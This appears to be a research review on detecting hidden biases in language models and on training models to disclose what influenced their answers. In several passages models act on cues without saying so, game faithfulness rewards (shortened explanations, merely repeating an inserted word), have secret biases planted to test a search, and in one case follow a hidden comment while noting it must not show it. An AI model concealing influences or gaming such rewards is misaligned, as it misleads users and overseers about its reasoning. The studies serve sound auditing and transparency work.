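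Testing many features requires a strict significance threshold, which makes the search miss real effects. With 1,600 pairs, a threshold of 0.001 and a flip rate of 20%, an effect must be about 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of detection. In a separate test of 281 features on Gemma-2-9B, edits that made loan applicants female or African-American raised approval by about two points, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.002. Both effects would have been significant in a test of ten features, but the threshold for 281 was 0.00018. Five runs of the loan search on Gemma 3 12B also gave somewhat different lists. A gender bias appeared in every run, but a bias towards ethnic minorities appeared in only two.

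Testing after every stage creates another risk of false alarms. Five equally spaced looks at the data, each with a threshold of 0.05, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. The search therefore uses the O'Brien–Fleming rule from clinical trials, which demands much stronger evidence early on. If t is the share of the inputs used so far, the threshold is

2[1 − Φ(z/√t)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the final threshold. For a final threshold of 0.0005, z is 3.48:

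| Share of inputs used | p-value needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 50% | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The early thresholds are so strict that they add almost nothing to the overall risk. Claude's preference for minority loan applicants was strong enough that the test stopped after 1,490 of the 2,500 applications.

The search also drops a feature early if its chance of reaching significance is below 1%. It estimates this chance once the feature has produced at least 25 flips, by simulating the remaining data and assuming the effect stays as measured so far. Dropping features this way can't cause false alarms, but it can discard a real effect that happens to look weak in the early data.

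The two stopping rules reduced the number of tested pairs by about 40% and the total cost by about a third, from roughly $7,500 to $5,043. Proposing the features cost $1.19, writing the edits about $1,250, and running the seven models on them about $3,500. Arcuschin and colleagues put the price at $97 per bias, but many of their 52 biases are versions of the same one. For example, they count four gender biases in hiring for Claude Sonnet 4. Counting each kind of feature once per model and task leaves about 31 biases, at roughly $160 each. For a new dataset of 1,000 inputs and 100 features, they estimate $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model tested.

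### What the search found

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, averaging 3.4. Every gender bias favoured women, and every bias about race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. In one pair of loan applications, the applicant was Andre Thompson, a 55-year-old janitor with a reported income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the income implausible for a janitor and suspected fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan.

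Working by hand with the same résumés, Karvonen and Marks had already found gender and race biases in hiring. The automatic search also found some less obvious features. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured loan applications in flawless English, the Gemma models also favoured a formal tone, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish.

Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict threshold excludes borderline findings. The threshold is a good reason to think there are more biases than they report, but not that the reported biases are larger than measured. Effects that barely pass a strict threshold tend to be overestimated, because chance helped them pass.

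To test whether the search detects known biases, they planted some in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 features, they instructed the model to favour one value or the other, either secretly or openly, which made 80 cases. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%) and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones, for an overall accuracy of 92.5%. It missed the other six because it wrongly marked the feature as cited by the model.

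This was a fairly easy test. The instructions required the model to *always* approve or reject based on the feature, which should produce a far larger effect than three points. The 20 features also came from the search's own proposals, so the test doesn't show how often o3 misses a feature. And every case contained a planted bias, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure false alarms on unbiased models.

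### Side effects that always push one way

These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that few demographic edits changed answers more than matched paraphrases did. Most of their tests did not measure the direction of the change and used 70 to 100 cases, too few to reveal a three-point effect. When they did measure direction, using thousands of biographies, they found a consistent gender shift.

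On DiscrimEval, the set of yes-or-no decisions about people, all six changes of gender or race raised the average log-odds of "yes" on both Llama models. But every comparison used the same reference profile, so if something about that profile's wording made "yes" less likely, all six differences would shift upward.

McNemar's test has the same weakness. It cancels random sensitivity to wording, which causes flips in both directions, but not a side effect that always shifts decisions in the same direction. Having one model write both versions, as in double rewriting, helps match their style but doesn't remove differences that always accompany one value of the feature. For example, "Caucasian janitor" is probably a rarer phrase than "African American janitor", and the oddness itself could affect a model's decision.

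Arcuschin and colleagues retested nine hiring features on Gemma 3 12B, generating new edits three times for each feature. All 27 measured effects were positive. Five of the features, including Microsoft Office skills and willingness to relocate, had not counted as significant in the search. Their effects averaged 2.0 points, compared with 1.6 for the four that had. Most of the five are things employers want, so small positive effects are unsurprising. But the model might also be biased toward whichever version had something added.

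For gender, the main results rule out that explanation. The models favoured women whether the search treated "male" or "female" as the feature to add, and whether the edits used pronouns, first names or explicit labels. For race, some edits changed only the name, which every résumé contains, so the oddness of the word "Caucasian" can't explain those results.

If doubt remains, the best control is a third version that has the suspected side effect but not the feature. To test whether a sentence about a Hindu temple matters because of the religion, a researcher could write an equally long sentence about a chess club and compare the two versions with McNemar's test. If the women's names in the edits sound more middle-class than the men's, the control is a pair of men's names that differ in class by the same amount. The same-gender name swaps of Young and Matthews are a control of this kind.

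Arcuschin and colleagues ran such a control for Spanish by adding fluency in other languages to 200 résumés:

| Change in acceptance rate (points) | Spanish | Mandarin | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.0 | +5.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Adding a language doesn't by itself explain the effect of Spanish. The researchers suspect that the models respond partly to the ethnicity that Spanish suggests. But the models might also favor Spanish because it is more useful than French or German in most American workplaces. None of these effects passed the corrected threshold, and the control did not include QwQ-32B, the model in which the search found the bias. A better control would combine each language with names that suggest different ethnicities.

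### Starting from patterns in the training data

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for a different kind of feature, superficial patterns in training data that a classifier uses as shortcuts. In the main task, the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training set, MNLI, the second sentence is more likely to be a contradiction if it contains a word such as "never" or "not", so a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever such a word appears.

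GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It must write each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether two sentences share more than two words. A program can then count how often the pattern occurs in the whole dataset and confirm that an edit has removed it.

Ravuru and Srivastava repaired faulty code and merged duplicates, which left 172 of the 625 proposed patterns. They kept those that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. They controlled the expected share of false positives among the findings, which is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction. They then selected the ten highest-scoring patterns.

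A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without the model using it, so GPT-4o next rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code checked that the pattern was gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new text without seeing the expected label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback and a list of its earlier attempts. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated label, by more than three points on average.

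Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. When the sentences no longer shared more than two words, the probability the model assigned to "follows" fell by 15 points. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 rewrites kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. One run cost $9.54 in language model fees, far less than the other search, mainly because the tested classifiers were small enough to run locally and each pattern needed at most a few hundred edits.

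The pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the test for both models. It combined a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the models probably don't use it. But the average drop was 7.4 points, more than twice the minimum, and the test had only 27 usable pairs. They calculate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the measured size, so the result doesn't settle whether the models use the pattern.

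They also tested 13 patterns in film reviews, such as words like "terrible" or "superb", and found no shortcuts. They consider this correct because such words are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. But the method could hardly have found any, because the rewriter had to preserve the opinion and so replaced "terrible" with another negative expression. The result shows that the model doesn't need that particular word, but it may still rely on words of that kind. Reassuringly, rewriting alone moved the predictions by less than a point on average, though matched paraphrases of the MNLI sentences would be a more direct control for the effect of rewriting.

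When a text contained several patterns, the rewriter removed them together, so the effect measured for each pattern was their combined effect. In a dataset of toxic comments, all ten patterns appeared to matter, with drops of 24 to 67 points, but several were overlapping lists of words about race. Nine still passed a stricter test on BERT that removed one pattern at a time.

### What each search can discover

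| | Arcuschin and colleagues | Ravuru and Srivastava |
|---|---|---|
| Source of proposals | 30 inputs | 5,000 training examples |
| What a feature must be | Something a rewriter can add or remove cleanly | Something a line of code can detect |
| Screening before the main test | Quality of the edits, and whether the model cites the feature | Association with the labels in the data |
| Typical discoveries | Religion, tone, ethnicity suggested by a name | Shared words, negative words, sentence length |

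Neither method could easily replace the other. A model might favor minority loan applicants because of later training meant to make it fair. The loan data would then show no link between ethnicity and the correct decision, so UNMASK would discard ethnicity before testing it. o3 is unlikely to guess that a model's decision depends on whether two sentences share three words, because that doesn't resemble any human prejudice.

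Both searches miss features that nobody proposes. If a feature appears in 1% of inputs, a random sample of 30 inputs has a 74% chance of missing it. Clustering helps only if the feature is concentrated in one kind of text. More examples don't guarantee coverage either. In the toxic comments, GPT-4o made 1,695 proposals, and the ten selected patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female". Adding features from people who know the field therefore makes sense, and the search by Arcuschin and colleagues allows this.

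Another option is to let the proposer study the model's behaviour. *BiasScope* (2026) searches for biases in models that grade answers. It adds known biases to the answers, and a second model looks for new biases in the grader's mistakes and its explanations of them. This directs the search to cases where the grader fails. But the known biases influence what the search finds, and the explanations may omit the features that an auditor most needs to discover.

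Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many features both missed. If one finds 20 real features, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the standard estimate from wildlife surveys is 20 × 15/10 = 30 features in total, five of them still undiscovered. Language models tend to suggest the same features, so the true total is probably higher.

Interactions between features are harder to find. A model might favour women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, and a test over both could show no effect because the preferences cancel out. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single software job for hiring, so they can't say whether the preference for women extends to other occupations. Testing every pair of their 90 hiring features would require four versions of each résumé for each of 4,005 pairs, about 89 times as many prompts as testing the features singly.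 A first step that needs no new responses is to repeat McNemar's test within each cluster of inputs.

Open-ended tasks have no approval or rejection to count. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest measuring some property of the response instead, such as its toxicity, but they did not test this. *RewardExplainer* (2026) avoids the problem by studying a reward model, whose output is already a score. It uses 50 pairs of responses and their scores to propose reasons for the model's preferences, then checks those reasons with counterfactual edits. It finds six possible biases, including preferences for padding and prestigious-sounding language. For a model that gives advice, somebody has to choose the measurement in advance, and the wrong choice can hide the effect. Career advice to women might score as highly for politeness and detail as advice to men, yet steer women towards lower-paid jobs.

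## Training a model to report what changed its answer

Arcuschin and colleagues compared models' decisions with and without particular features and found some that changed the decisions but didn't appear in the models' written reasoning. Researchers can use the same kind of comparison to train a model to disclose such influences. They label each case by whether the feature changed the model's answer (the influence label), then train the model to mention the feature if it did and leave it out otherwise.

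The second half of that rule is as important as the first. Suppose 1,000 questions each come with a user's suggested answer, and the suggestion changes a model's answer to 200 of them. The table gives invented results for three ways of reporting this:

| | Always mentions it | Never mentions it | Mentions it selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential, mentioned | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| Influential, not mentioned | 0 | 200 | 40 |
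| Not influential, mentioned | 800 | 0 | 80 |
| Not influential, not mentioned | 0 | 800 | 720 |
| Influential cases mentioned | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| All reports that are correct | 20% | 80% | 88% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Rewarding a model only for mentioning influential suggestions would favour one that always mentions suggestions, although its reports would contain no information about influence. Rewarding every correct report, including correct silence, removes that incentive but favours a model that never mentions them, which is right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of case equal weight by averaging the share of influential cases in which the model mentions the suggestion and the share of non-influential cases in which it doesn't. Always mentioning the suggestion, never mentioning it and mentioning it at random all score 0.50. Training on equal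 numbers of influential and non-influential examples has a similar effect.

### Correcting the last line of the answer

Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, trains the part of the response that a user reads. The prompt asks the model to end with a line that begins "RELIED ON:" and names any supplied information its answer depends on, or reads "none". The researchers then run the model four times without the information to decide whether to label it influential. They count any suggestion the model didn't follow as non-influential.

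They keep the model's reasoning and answer word for word and replace only the last line. If a suggestion was influential, the new line names "your suggested answer" and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". If not, the line reads "none". They then fine-tune the model on these corrected responses, using up to two non-influential examples for each influential one. For Qwen3-8B, they built about 27,500 examples without human labeling, covering user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers.

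In October 2026, the researchers also tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each question came once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Here are five of them, with Qwen3-8B for comparison:

| Model | Influential suggestions mentioned | Non-influential suggestions mentioned | Balanced accuracy |
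|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

GPT-5 mini disclosed influential suggestions most often, but it credited suggestions almost as often when they made no difference. A model can score low even when suggestions rarely change its answers without the user knowing. Suggestions changed Claude Opus 5.5's answer in 126 of about 3,400 responses, and undisclosed influence affected only about 3% of its responses. They changed untrained Qwen3-8B's answer in 897.

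On the main test, which used 105 trivia questions, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. The untrained model left out every influential suggestion. After training, it left out 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the non-influential ones. Qwen3-14B rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and two small DeepSeek models rose from about 0.6 to 0.85 and 0.87. When Zhou and colleagues gave each training example the last line of another example chosen at random, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50, so the gain came from the labels, not from practice in writing such lines. Stating the rule in the prompt raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score only to 0.56.

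These scores make the method look more useful than it is, because a trivial rule does nearly as well. The rule credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, and scores between 0.76 and 0.89 on the trained models' answers because a model rarely reaches the suggested wrong answer by itself. On the 1,708 questions, the rule beat both trained DeepSeek models, by 0.87 to 0.80 and by 0.82 to 0.79. Users can already see whether an answer matches their suggestion, but not whether the model would have given that answer anyway. The benefit of training is therefore better measured among matching answers, where the rule scores exactly 0.50 and CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77.

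Across six kinds of information, the trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong about whether the information had changed its answer in 339 of 2,121 responses, or about one in six. Annotators examined 50 omissions, where the model failed to report an influence, and 50 false credits, where it reported one that was absent. In 48 of the false credits, the model would have given the same answer without help. For example, it said that Monopoly has 32 houses in all four runs without a suggestion, but when a user suggested 32, it wrote that it would not have given this answer otherwise. In 32 of the omissions, it presented an answer it had taken from the prompt as its own knowledge.

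Both kinds of error were more common when the model was unsure of the answer. It falsely credited 16% of matching suggestions and other information with changing its answer when all four comparison runs gave the same answer, and 40% when only three did. Some of these apparent errors may be due to wrong labels, since four runs are a small sample.

### Rewarding explanations that match the label

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They edit questions in two ways. One inserts a random word, such as "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". The other adds someone's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Let *I* be 1 if the edit changed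 the model's decision and 0 if it did not, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted text and 0 if it does not. The reward is

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

The model first answers the edited question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer in a new context and sample 16 explanations. Training adjusts only how the model explains the answer, so the model can't earn a reward by changing the answer itself. The edit influenced the answer in half of the examples, so a model that never mentions the edit earns no more than one that always does.

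Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between *I* and *M*. If half the edits are influential and the model mentions half of them overall, this correlation equals the share of influential edits it mentions minus the share of non-influential ones it mentions. A correlation of 0.664 then corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Training used two tasks, one about whether one sentence follows from another and one about social situations. The last column gives results on two other tasks, which test common sense and multi-step reasoning:

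| Model and edit | Before training | After training | After training, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

Three of the four correlations fell to between 0.07 and 0.25 on the new tasks, so most of what the models learned did not carry over. The paper emphasises the fourth, 0.691, and calls generalisation across datasets consistent. The influence labels also came from the models before training, so they may no longer describe the trained models.

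Cheah and colleagues found that models could learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. They trained other copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit had changed their decision. After this training, Qwen3-8B's answers correlated at 0.55 with the actual effects of random words and at about 0.6 with those of opinions. But when the models trained this way had to explain their decisions, they usually did not mention the edits.

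Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model could copy large parts of the prompt so that its explanation always included the inserted text, or it could write less to reduce the risk of unwanted mentions. They found no significant increase in copying among correct mentions, but explanations became shorter, especially those that didn't mention the edit. They acknowledge that shorter explanations may leave out context that a human reviewer needs.

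A more serious weakness is that repeating the inserted word is enough to count as a mention. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and one option is to give them in an organized fashion. Inserting "tutorially" before "organized" made Llama choose a different option. After training, its explanation was that Remy would not worry about whether the directions were "organized in a tutorially fashion". This earned the full reward, although the explanation did not include the fact that the word had changed the answer, and a reader unaware of the edit would probably not guess it.

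Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this reward on CREDIT's task, and Qwen3-8B stayed near chance at 0.51. The suggestion did not influence about 79% of its sampled responses, so a model that never mentioned the suggestion would already get most of the reward. During training, Qwen3-8B mentioned influential suggestions only 2% to 5% of the time. At 3%, about four in five groups of eight influenced responses would contain no mention to reinforce.

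Their version also trained the whole response, so the model could earn the reward by resisting the suggestion and correctly reporting "none". Its accuracy did rise from 0.63 to 0.79 during training. Training a model to ignore a feature can be useful, but it is a different goal from training it to report one. Cheah and colleagues avoid both problems by balancing the examples and training only the explanation. The failed re-run is therefore weak evidence against their method, and Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about it.

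### Having a second model predict the other answer

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) judge a model's reasoning by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the prompt includes the cue "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The model reasons about the question and answers B. A second model, the simulator, reads the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is correct.

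This penalises both omissions and false mentions. If the model answered B only because of the professor and its reasoning omits this, the simulator will probably predict that the answer without the cue is still B, but it is actually A. If the reasoning falsely attributes the answer to the professor, the simulator will predict A, but the actual answer is B. Just repeating the word "professor" doesn't help the simulator, so the shortcut in the "tutorially" example would be less likely to succeed.

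When the model's reasoning leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning. If the cue is influential, the rewrite first argues for the answer the model gives without the cue, then says that the cue changed the answer. The copy tries up to ten times, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely. Examples get five times the weight if seeing the reasoning, rather than the answer alone, changes whether the simulator predicts correctly, in either direction.

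One test question described a woman who ate the last doughnut although her husband had said he was saving it. The user asked whether this was morally unacceptable and suggested that it was not. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, called the act minor and answered no, without discussing the user's opinion. After training, it called the act "clearly inconsiderate" and wrote that it would normally answer yes. It added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no.

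Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points on prompts with cues. Their measure is the geometric mean of the two shares that balanced accuracy averages, which gives lower scores to one-sided models. A model that mentions 10% of influential cues and no others scores 0.55 on balanced accuracy but only 0.32 on this measure. The gain is therefore not directly comparable with CREDIT's 37 points, but it is clearly large. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator could detect 87% of influential cues from the reasoning, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

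The method helped far less with general edits, raising the simulator's accuracy by about two points. In these edits, a language model writes a related question, for example by swapping "most" for "least" or asking about a different object. Part of the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, since a simulator that saw only the answers also improved. On two datasets, the advantage of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On two others, the improvement came from the answers alone, and there was no improvement on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

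In a further experiment, Hase and Potts moved the cue from the first prompt to the second, so the model had to explain in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. At test time, it guessed which cue to discuss and often chose the wrong one. This suggests that general edits are harder because a model can report the influence of text in front of it but can't list every change that might alter its answer.

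Rewriting was about five times as fast as reinforcement learning on sampled reasoning alone. It reached a score of 78% on cues after two hours, while reinforcement learning needed more than ten. It also did better on cues absent from training, scoring 81% compared with about 67%. The likely reason is a shortage of good examples, which also affected the re-run by Zhou and colleagues. When a model's reasoning rarely mentions an influence, reinforcement learning has little to reward, but a rewriter can produce a mention for almost every cue. For general edits, rewriting worked at most 70% to 80% of the time, so Hase and Potts combined it with 16 samples per question.

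Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133. In the study by Cheah and colleagues, reinforcement learning shortened explanations. The difference makes sense because extra detail can help a simulator, but under Cheah and colleagues' reward each extra sentence risks an unwanted mention.

Training hardly helped with dissuading cues, which count against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on persuading cues but only from 53% to 57% on dissuading ones. Hase and Potts trained and tested on the same four dissuading cues, so the problem was not just a failure to transfer to new cues. The model learned the training examples perfectly but did no better on new questions. Hase and Potts cite earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly. That may be part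 of the cause, but it doesn't explain why the model could learn the training examples, and the paper doesn't settle the question.

### Disclosure in the reasoning or in the answer

CREDIT puts the report in the final answer, Cheah and colleagues put it in an explanation after the decision, and Hase and Potts put it in the reasoning before the decision. Verbalization fine-tuning, an earlier method that Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025, also trains the reasoning. They use a monitor, a model that reads the reasoning, to find cases where a cue changed the answer but its influence isn't disclosed in the reasoning. They then rewrite the reasoning to disclose it and train on the result. This corrects omissions but not false claims that a cue mattered. In Hase and Potts's comparison on gpt-oss-120b, verbalization fine-tuning improved detection of influential cues by five points, while their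 own method improved it by 27.

Zhou and colleagues applied verbalization fine-tuning using the same kind of influence labels as CREDIT. In each influential example, they added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the user's suggestion was shaping the answer. The trained Qwen3-8B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in the final line, so for this model at least, learning to admit an influence in the reasoning did not lead it to tell the user. The scores were similar, at 0.73 and 0.50, when they excluded the final line from training, so the low score does not seem to come from that line still reading "none" in 59% of the influential training examples.

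Training the answer doesn't fix the reasoning either. Qwen3-8B often drafts its "RELIED ON" line while reasoning. After CREDIT training, the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of responses with a draft, up from 2% before. One question was which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, and a tag in the prompt wrongly marked Fidel Castro as the verified answer. The model correctly wrote in its reasoning that it was relying on the tag, then answered "Fidel Castro" and wrote that it had relied on nothing.

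Where the model should report an influence therefore depends on who needs to know about it. In another example from Hase and Potts, a hidden comment in a physics question marks the wrong option as correct and includes a note that the model should not see it. After training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that the comment "seems wrong physically", decided to follow it anyway, and noted that it must not show the comment. Its final answer was a single letter, so a user who received only the answer would miss the comment's influence, which a monitor that reads the reasoning would catch.

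Where the model reports an influence also affects how much the training changes its decisions. Reasoning comes before the answer, so new reasoning can lead to a new answer. With a correct suggestion, Qwen3-8B answered 87% of questions correctly before training, 94% after verbalization fine-tuning and 86% after CREDIT. The extra correct answers mean that training changed which suggestions influenced the model, even though they may look like a benefit.

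Hase and Potts found that giving more weight to examples in which the reasoning corrects the simulator has a similar side effect. It rewards the model for following the cue, because the cue changed the answer in most of those examples. They chose a weight of five because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models.

CREDIT's results also depend on which words the model is trained on. Training only on the answer and its last line scored 0.88, slightly better than training on the whole response. When trained only on the last line, the model wrote that line and omitted the answer in 109 of 120 responses.

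### Predicting its own answers and another model's

A model that could observe what drives its own answers should learn to report those influences more accurately than a different model could. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They added hints such as "Hint: B" to MMLU questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when the hint was removed, which happened about half the time. They then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict these results.

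| Predicting Qwen3-8B's response | Fully correct predictions | Correct answer predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% |

A prediction is fully correct if it gets right both whether the answer would change and what the answer would be. The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Li and colleagues also replaced part of Qwen3-8B's internal activity with activity from another prompt. The trained copy again predicted the outcome better than Llama did (64.0% versus 54.1%). They conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings.

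The results with hints have a simpler explanation, though. A copy of Qwen3-8B can predict what the original would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself, since it will usually make the same mistakes. Llama has to learn which questions Qwen3-8B gets wrong, and how. The copy's advantage may come from shared knowledge of the exam material rather than from any ability to observe what caused an answer. A useful control would show both models Qwen3-8B's answer without the hint and ask only whether the hint changes it.

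Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that much of a model's accuracy about itself can be explained by information available to an outside observer. Among answers that matched the suggestion, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer scored 0.78 at predicting whether the suggestion had influenced the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's own report raised the score to 0.87. Zhou and colleagues also asked the untrained Qwen3-8B whether it knew each answer, expecting suggestions to matter more when it did not. Even with a threshold chosen to favour this method, its balanced accuracy was only 0.63 to 0.73, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for CREDIT. The model's report does add information, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the model observes its own processes.

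For many uses, an accurate report is enough, wherever the accuracy comes from. The source matters more in unfamiliar cases, because a model that has learned only that suggestions tend to change its answers to obscure questions will give wrong reports when that pattern fails.

Li and colleagues train a copy of the model to describe the original. The original's behaviour stays the same, so training can't make the labels out of date, but the user has to consult a second model.

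### Transfer to other kinds of information

A model trained to disclose one kind of influence doesn't automatically disclose others, and can get worse at it. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B once on user suggestions alone and once on all four kinds of information. The last three rows are kinds that neither version saw in training:

| Balanced accuracy | Untrained | Trained on suggestions only | Trained on four kinds |
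|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Tag marking an answer as verified | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User who claims expertise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The version trained on suggestions had learned to report relying on either "your suggested answer" or nothing. In 63 of the 75 cases where a tool output had changed its answer, it reported relying on nothing. For a company that uses the model with a search tool, such a version could be worse than one without this training, because it would confidently and falsely tell users that the answer was its own.

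Training on four kinds of inserted text helped with two of the three new kinds, but some of that gain depended on wording. When the researchers rephrased the inserted text, the gain fell from 0.24 to 0.04 for the tag and from 0.11 to 0.08 for claimed expertise, partly because the untrained model did better on the new wording. The original gain of 0.24 for the tag also falls to 0.13 if copying the tag into the last line counts as a disclosure. Training also helped with text from another source. On long passages written to argue for wrong answers to science questions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

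The failure on system prompts, the developer's instructions to the model, is the most worrying because users usually can't see them. When a neutral note in the system prompt gave a wrong answer, the trained model answered correctly only 1% of the time, so it almost always followed the note. But it disclosed the influence of such notes in only 2% of cases. Changing the instruction to mention system prompts made little difference in tests with another kind of note. The obvious remedy would be to include system prompts in the training data, which Zhou and colleagues did not try.

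Prompts with two conflicting sources were also difficult. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.64 to 0.75, but when another AI's answer had influenced the model, it credited that source less than 10% of the time. A simple rule that credited whichever source had proposed the model's answer scored 0.84. Adding about 5,500 two-source examples to the training data raised a DeepSeek model's score from 0.77 to 0.82 but did not help Qwen3-8B.

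Cheah and colleagues found little transfer between random words and opinions. According to their results table, training Llama on opinions raised its correlation on random words from 0.05 to 0.18. In the other three combinations of model and edit, the correlation stayed within 0.02 of the untrained model's. In the text, they describe the Llama result as transfer in the opposite direction, from random words to opinions, and argue that it suggests an abstract rule because a model can't learn a fixed template from arbitrary words. That argument doesn't apply if the model was trained on opinions, as the table shows.

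Counterfactual Simulation Training generalized better, as long as the edit was still a persuading cue. Hase and Potts trained models on six cues, and the models also improved on six others. After training only on MMLU questions with cues, a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, improved from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical exam questions with cues. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and general edits, and trained separate models for the two.

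## Training reward models and policies on edited pairs

A model that accurately reports an influence is still subject to it. An applicant whose religion might sway a loan decision would rather face a model that ignores religion than one that reports using it. Developers can try to make a model ignore such features by training on edited pairs. They can train the policy, which writes the answers or makes the decisions, or the reward model, whose scores guide the policy's training. If the reward model gives padded answers higher scores, the policy learns to write them.

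Training needs both sensitivity pairs, where the edit should change the score, and invariance pairs, where it should not. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the answer is "Boil it for nine minutes for a firm yolk." Changing "nine" to "two" makes the answer wrong, so the score should fall. Changing the answer to "For a firm yolk, boil it for nine minutes" alters only the word order, so the score should stay the same. Measuring a reward model, as RATE does, only requires knowing what the edit changed, but training one also requires deciding whether that change should matter. If that decision is wrong, the model will learn from the mistake.

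### How Crome makes its pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that makes both kinds. It starts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs of answers with the better answer marked. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with its two answers and lists five attributes that determine quality. When one user asked for a table of two potential causes of global warming, Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, in order of importance.

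Gemini makes sensitivity pairs by improving the worse answer or degrading the better one on a single attribute, with instructions to leave the rest unchanged. The reward model then learns to prefer the improved version to its original, and the original to its degraded version.

Crome creates invariance pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. If both answers are about global warming and the question is about eggs, neither answer is useful, so the pair is labeled a tie, however much the answers differ in length or layout. This means nobody has to list the superficial features that a reward model might exploit.

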